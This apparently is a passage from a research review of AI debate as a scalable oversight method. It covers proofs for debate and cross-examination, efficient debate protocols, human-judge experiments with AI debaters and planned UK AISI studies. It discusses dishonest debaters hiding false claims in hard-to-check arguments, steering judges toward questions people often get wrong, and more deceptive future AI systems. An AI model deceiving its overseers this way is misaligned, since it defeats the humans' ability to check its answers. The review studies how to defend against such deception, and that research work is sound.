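Researchers can avoid the differences between people and AI by proving what would happen if both debaters played perfectly. Perfect players have no weak skills, so an unusual mix of abilities cannot reverse a ranking proved this way. Irving and colleagues proved such results for direct judging and debate, and Barnes and colleagues did so for cross-examination.

| Help for the judge | Class of problems | What the judge can settle |
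|---|---|---|
| One system offers a solution | NP | Problems with a solution short enough to check, such as a large sudoku |
| Two systems debate | PSPACE | Problems that may take very long to solve but need limited memory, such as who wins a board game with limited turns |
| Two systems debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read |

Each class includes the ones above it, so under this theory, debate ranks above direct judging and cross-examination ranks above ordinary debate. Mathematicians believe that each class contains problems that the ones above it don't, but among these three classes they have proved only that NEXP is larger than NP.

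Cross-examination helps when a computation's states are too large to write out, because the honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater for a single digit of one state.

Real debaters may not be able to use the strategies these proofs rely on. In the proof for ordinary debate, the honest debater has to know which of the opponent's claims is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding a false claim may take far more computing power than making one. A structure could therefore rank first with perfect players, who have unlimited computing power, and still do badly with the strongest AI systems anyone can build.

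### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes a protocol that limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If a task takes T steps to do directly, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, ignoring constant factors, or about 20 million for a million-step task. The number of human judgments stays fixed however large T is, and the honest debater has the advantage even over a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The protocol also allows for chance variation in human judgments, whereas Irving and colleagues' original method of checking a long simulation by repeatedly halving it worked only if the simulation involved no chance.

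The honest debater must still be able to work through the whole task, which is impossible for many large arguments. If every claim depends on 99 others and the argument has ten levels, the bottom level contains about 10^20 claims.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addressed larger arguments by requiring them to be stable, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims do not change the conclusion. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as the opponent. Li and colleagues see two weaknesses in this guarantee. It holds only on average, so trained debaters might still be dishonest on a small share of questions. The honest debater's winning strategy may also depend in a complicated way on the opponent's strategy, which would make it harder to learn.

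Li and colleagues' own protocol, from October 2026, removes both weaknesses for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into supporting claims. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one supporting claim to examine next. They repeat this until they reach a claim a person can check directly.

Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her claim. If she says 66 do but fewer than half really do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If she says only 50 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. The rules can therefore make Alice lose if she relies on such a narrow margin.

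Li and colleagues express this sensitivity as a number, ρ, which is about 4 when there are 66 supporting papers and rises to 50 when there are only 50. If the rules limit ρ at every level of an argument with d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom level would instead take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments.

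Honest play is each side's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other side does. Bob's way of choosing claims works against any liar, including an unfamiliar debater with unusual abilities.

Li and colleagues also prove a relative result much like the ones Irving and Askell hoped for. Any protocol that only asks people questions and takes their answers as given needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d to settle these arguments reliably. Apart from fairly small factors, their protocol is therefore as good as any other of this type, including those not yet invented.

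### What the proofs assume

In Li and colleagues' model, a person's answer to each question at the bottom level is correct by definition. Real people make mistakes, and a debater could steer the dispute towards questions that people usually get wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) wanted assumptions about human error that experiments could verify. Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could verify an assumed error rate, since many of the questions people would face have no known answer. Experiments can measure errors on questions with known answers, but researchers would then have to assume that people do about as well on the others.

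The honest debater also needs a stable argument, which may not exist. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics could have more than 30 steps. If an argument needs all of its 30 supporting claims, ρ is 30, and an honest debater would lose under a limit of 4. The debater might find several independent lines of evidence instead. If not, the protocol would reject a true answer, which is safer than accepting a false one but makes debate less useful.

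The proofs also describe how the work grows as problems get larger, so they can't show which of two structures is better for a ten-minute debate on a small question. And they assume that training finds the honest strategy. A proof can guide the choice of rules, but experiments are still needed to test whether its assumptions are realistic. Experiments with people are well suited to testing the assumptions about judges.

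### AI debaters before human judges

Researchers can now test current AI systems directly with human judges, instead of guessing how results from people playing the AI would carry over to them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

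These results compare judges' accuracy before and after debate or consultancy, and the two groups started at different levels. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. If so, the 8.9-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). The experiment is stronger evidence that debate helps human judges than that debate should rank above consultancy.

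AI judges would be a poor substitute for people at this stage. When Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges no beliefs in advance, accuracy after debate rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. At most, researchers could use AI judges to discard structures that fail badly.

AI debaters, like people, sometimes avoid lying. Carro and colleagues had to tell each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a general view of the topic, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up arguing for the same position in different words. More deceptive future systems might not avoid lying, so a ranking measured with current AI debaters also has to hold for those systems.

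### Whether human stand-ins are still useful

The main argument against using people in the AI role is cost. In the student essay *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, Motmans argues that language models have removed the need for expert human debaters, whom he considers expensive and inefficient. AI systems can write debates much faster than people, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues provide software for comparing protocols automatically. AI debaters are also more like the systems developers want to oversee.

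Experiments with people still have some advantages. Experimenters can ask a physicist to mislead a layperson about a physics problem and know fairly well what each of them understands. The gap in understanding is harder to measure with AI debaters. Carro and colleagues inferred it from scores on standard tests, which they acknowledged was a limited measure.

People can also explain what went wrong, as Barnes did when she recognised the problem of obfuscated arguments in one of her own debates. An AI debater can explain its reasoning too, but researchers cannot be sure that the explanation is accurate. A small group of people can also test new rules in an afternoon and change them when somebody finds a loophole.

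In 2026, people in the AI role are therefore probably more useful for finding faults in a structure than for measuring how much better it is than another. Once people have tried and failed to break a structure, AI debaters can provide a more relevant comparison at lower cost.

### Planned studies

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends using human participants where language models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol. It also proposes studying how to improve human judges, for example by weighting their judgments by confidence or letting them discuss a question before judging it.

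The agenda lists several open problems for human-participant studies of debate and similar protocols. Researchers could begin with small trials to improve the studies' design. They could then test whether cross-examination helps, since later studies such as Michael and colleagues' left it out, though UK AISI warns that this needs careful design. The agenda also proposes running prover-estimator debate with people, which it describes as untested, and measuring how well it works.

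These studies are proposals, and the agenda gives no results or completion dates for them. Pfau explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that AISI's alignment team funds research and works on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The studies may therefore depend partly on researchers outside AISI.

UK AISI also wants experiments on how small changes affect oversight protocols when people take part, and it knows of no earlier work on this. Such experiments could test the stability that prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol both require. If slightly rewording one supporting claim often changed the verdict, the protocols' guarantees would not apply to those debates, however capable the debaters were.
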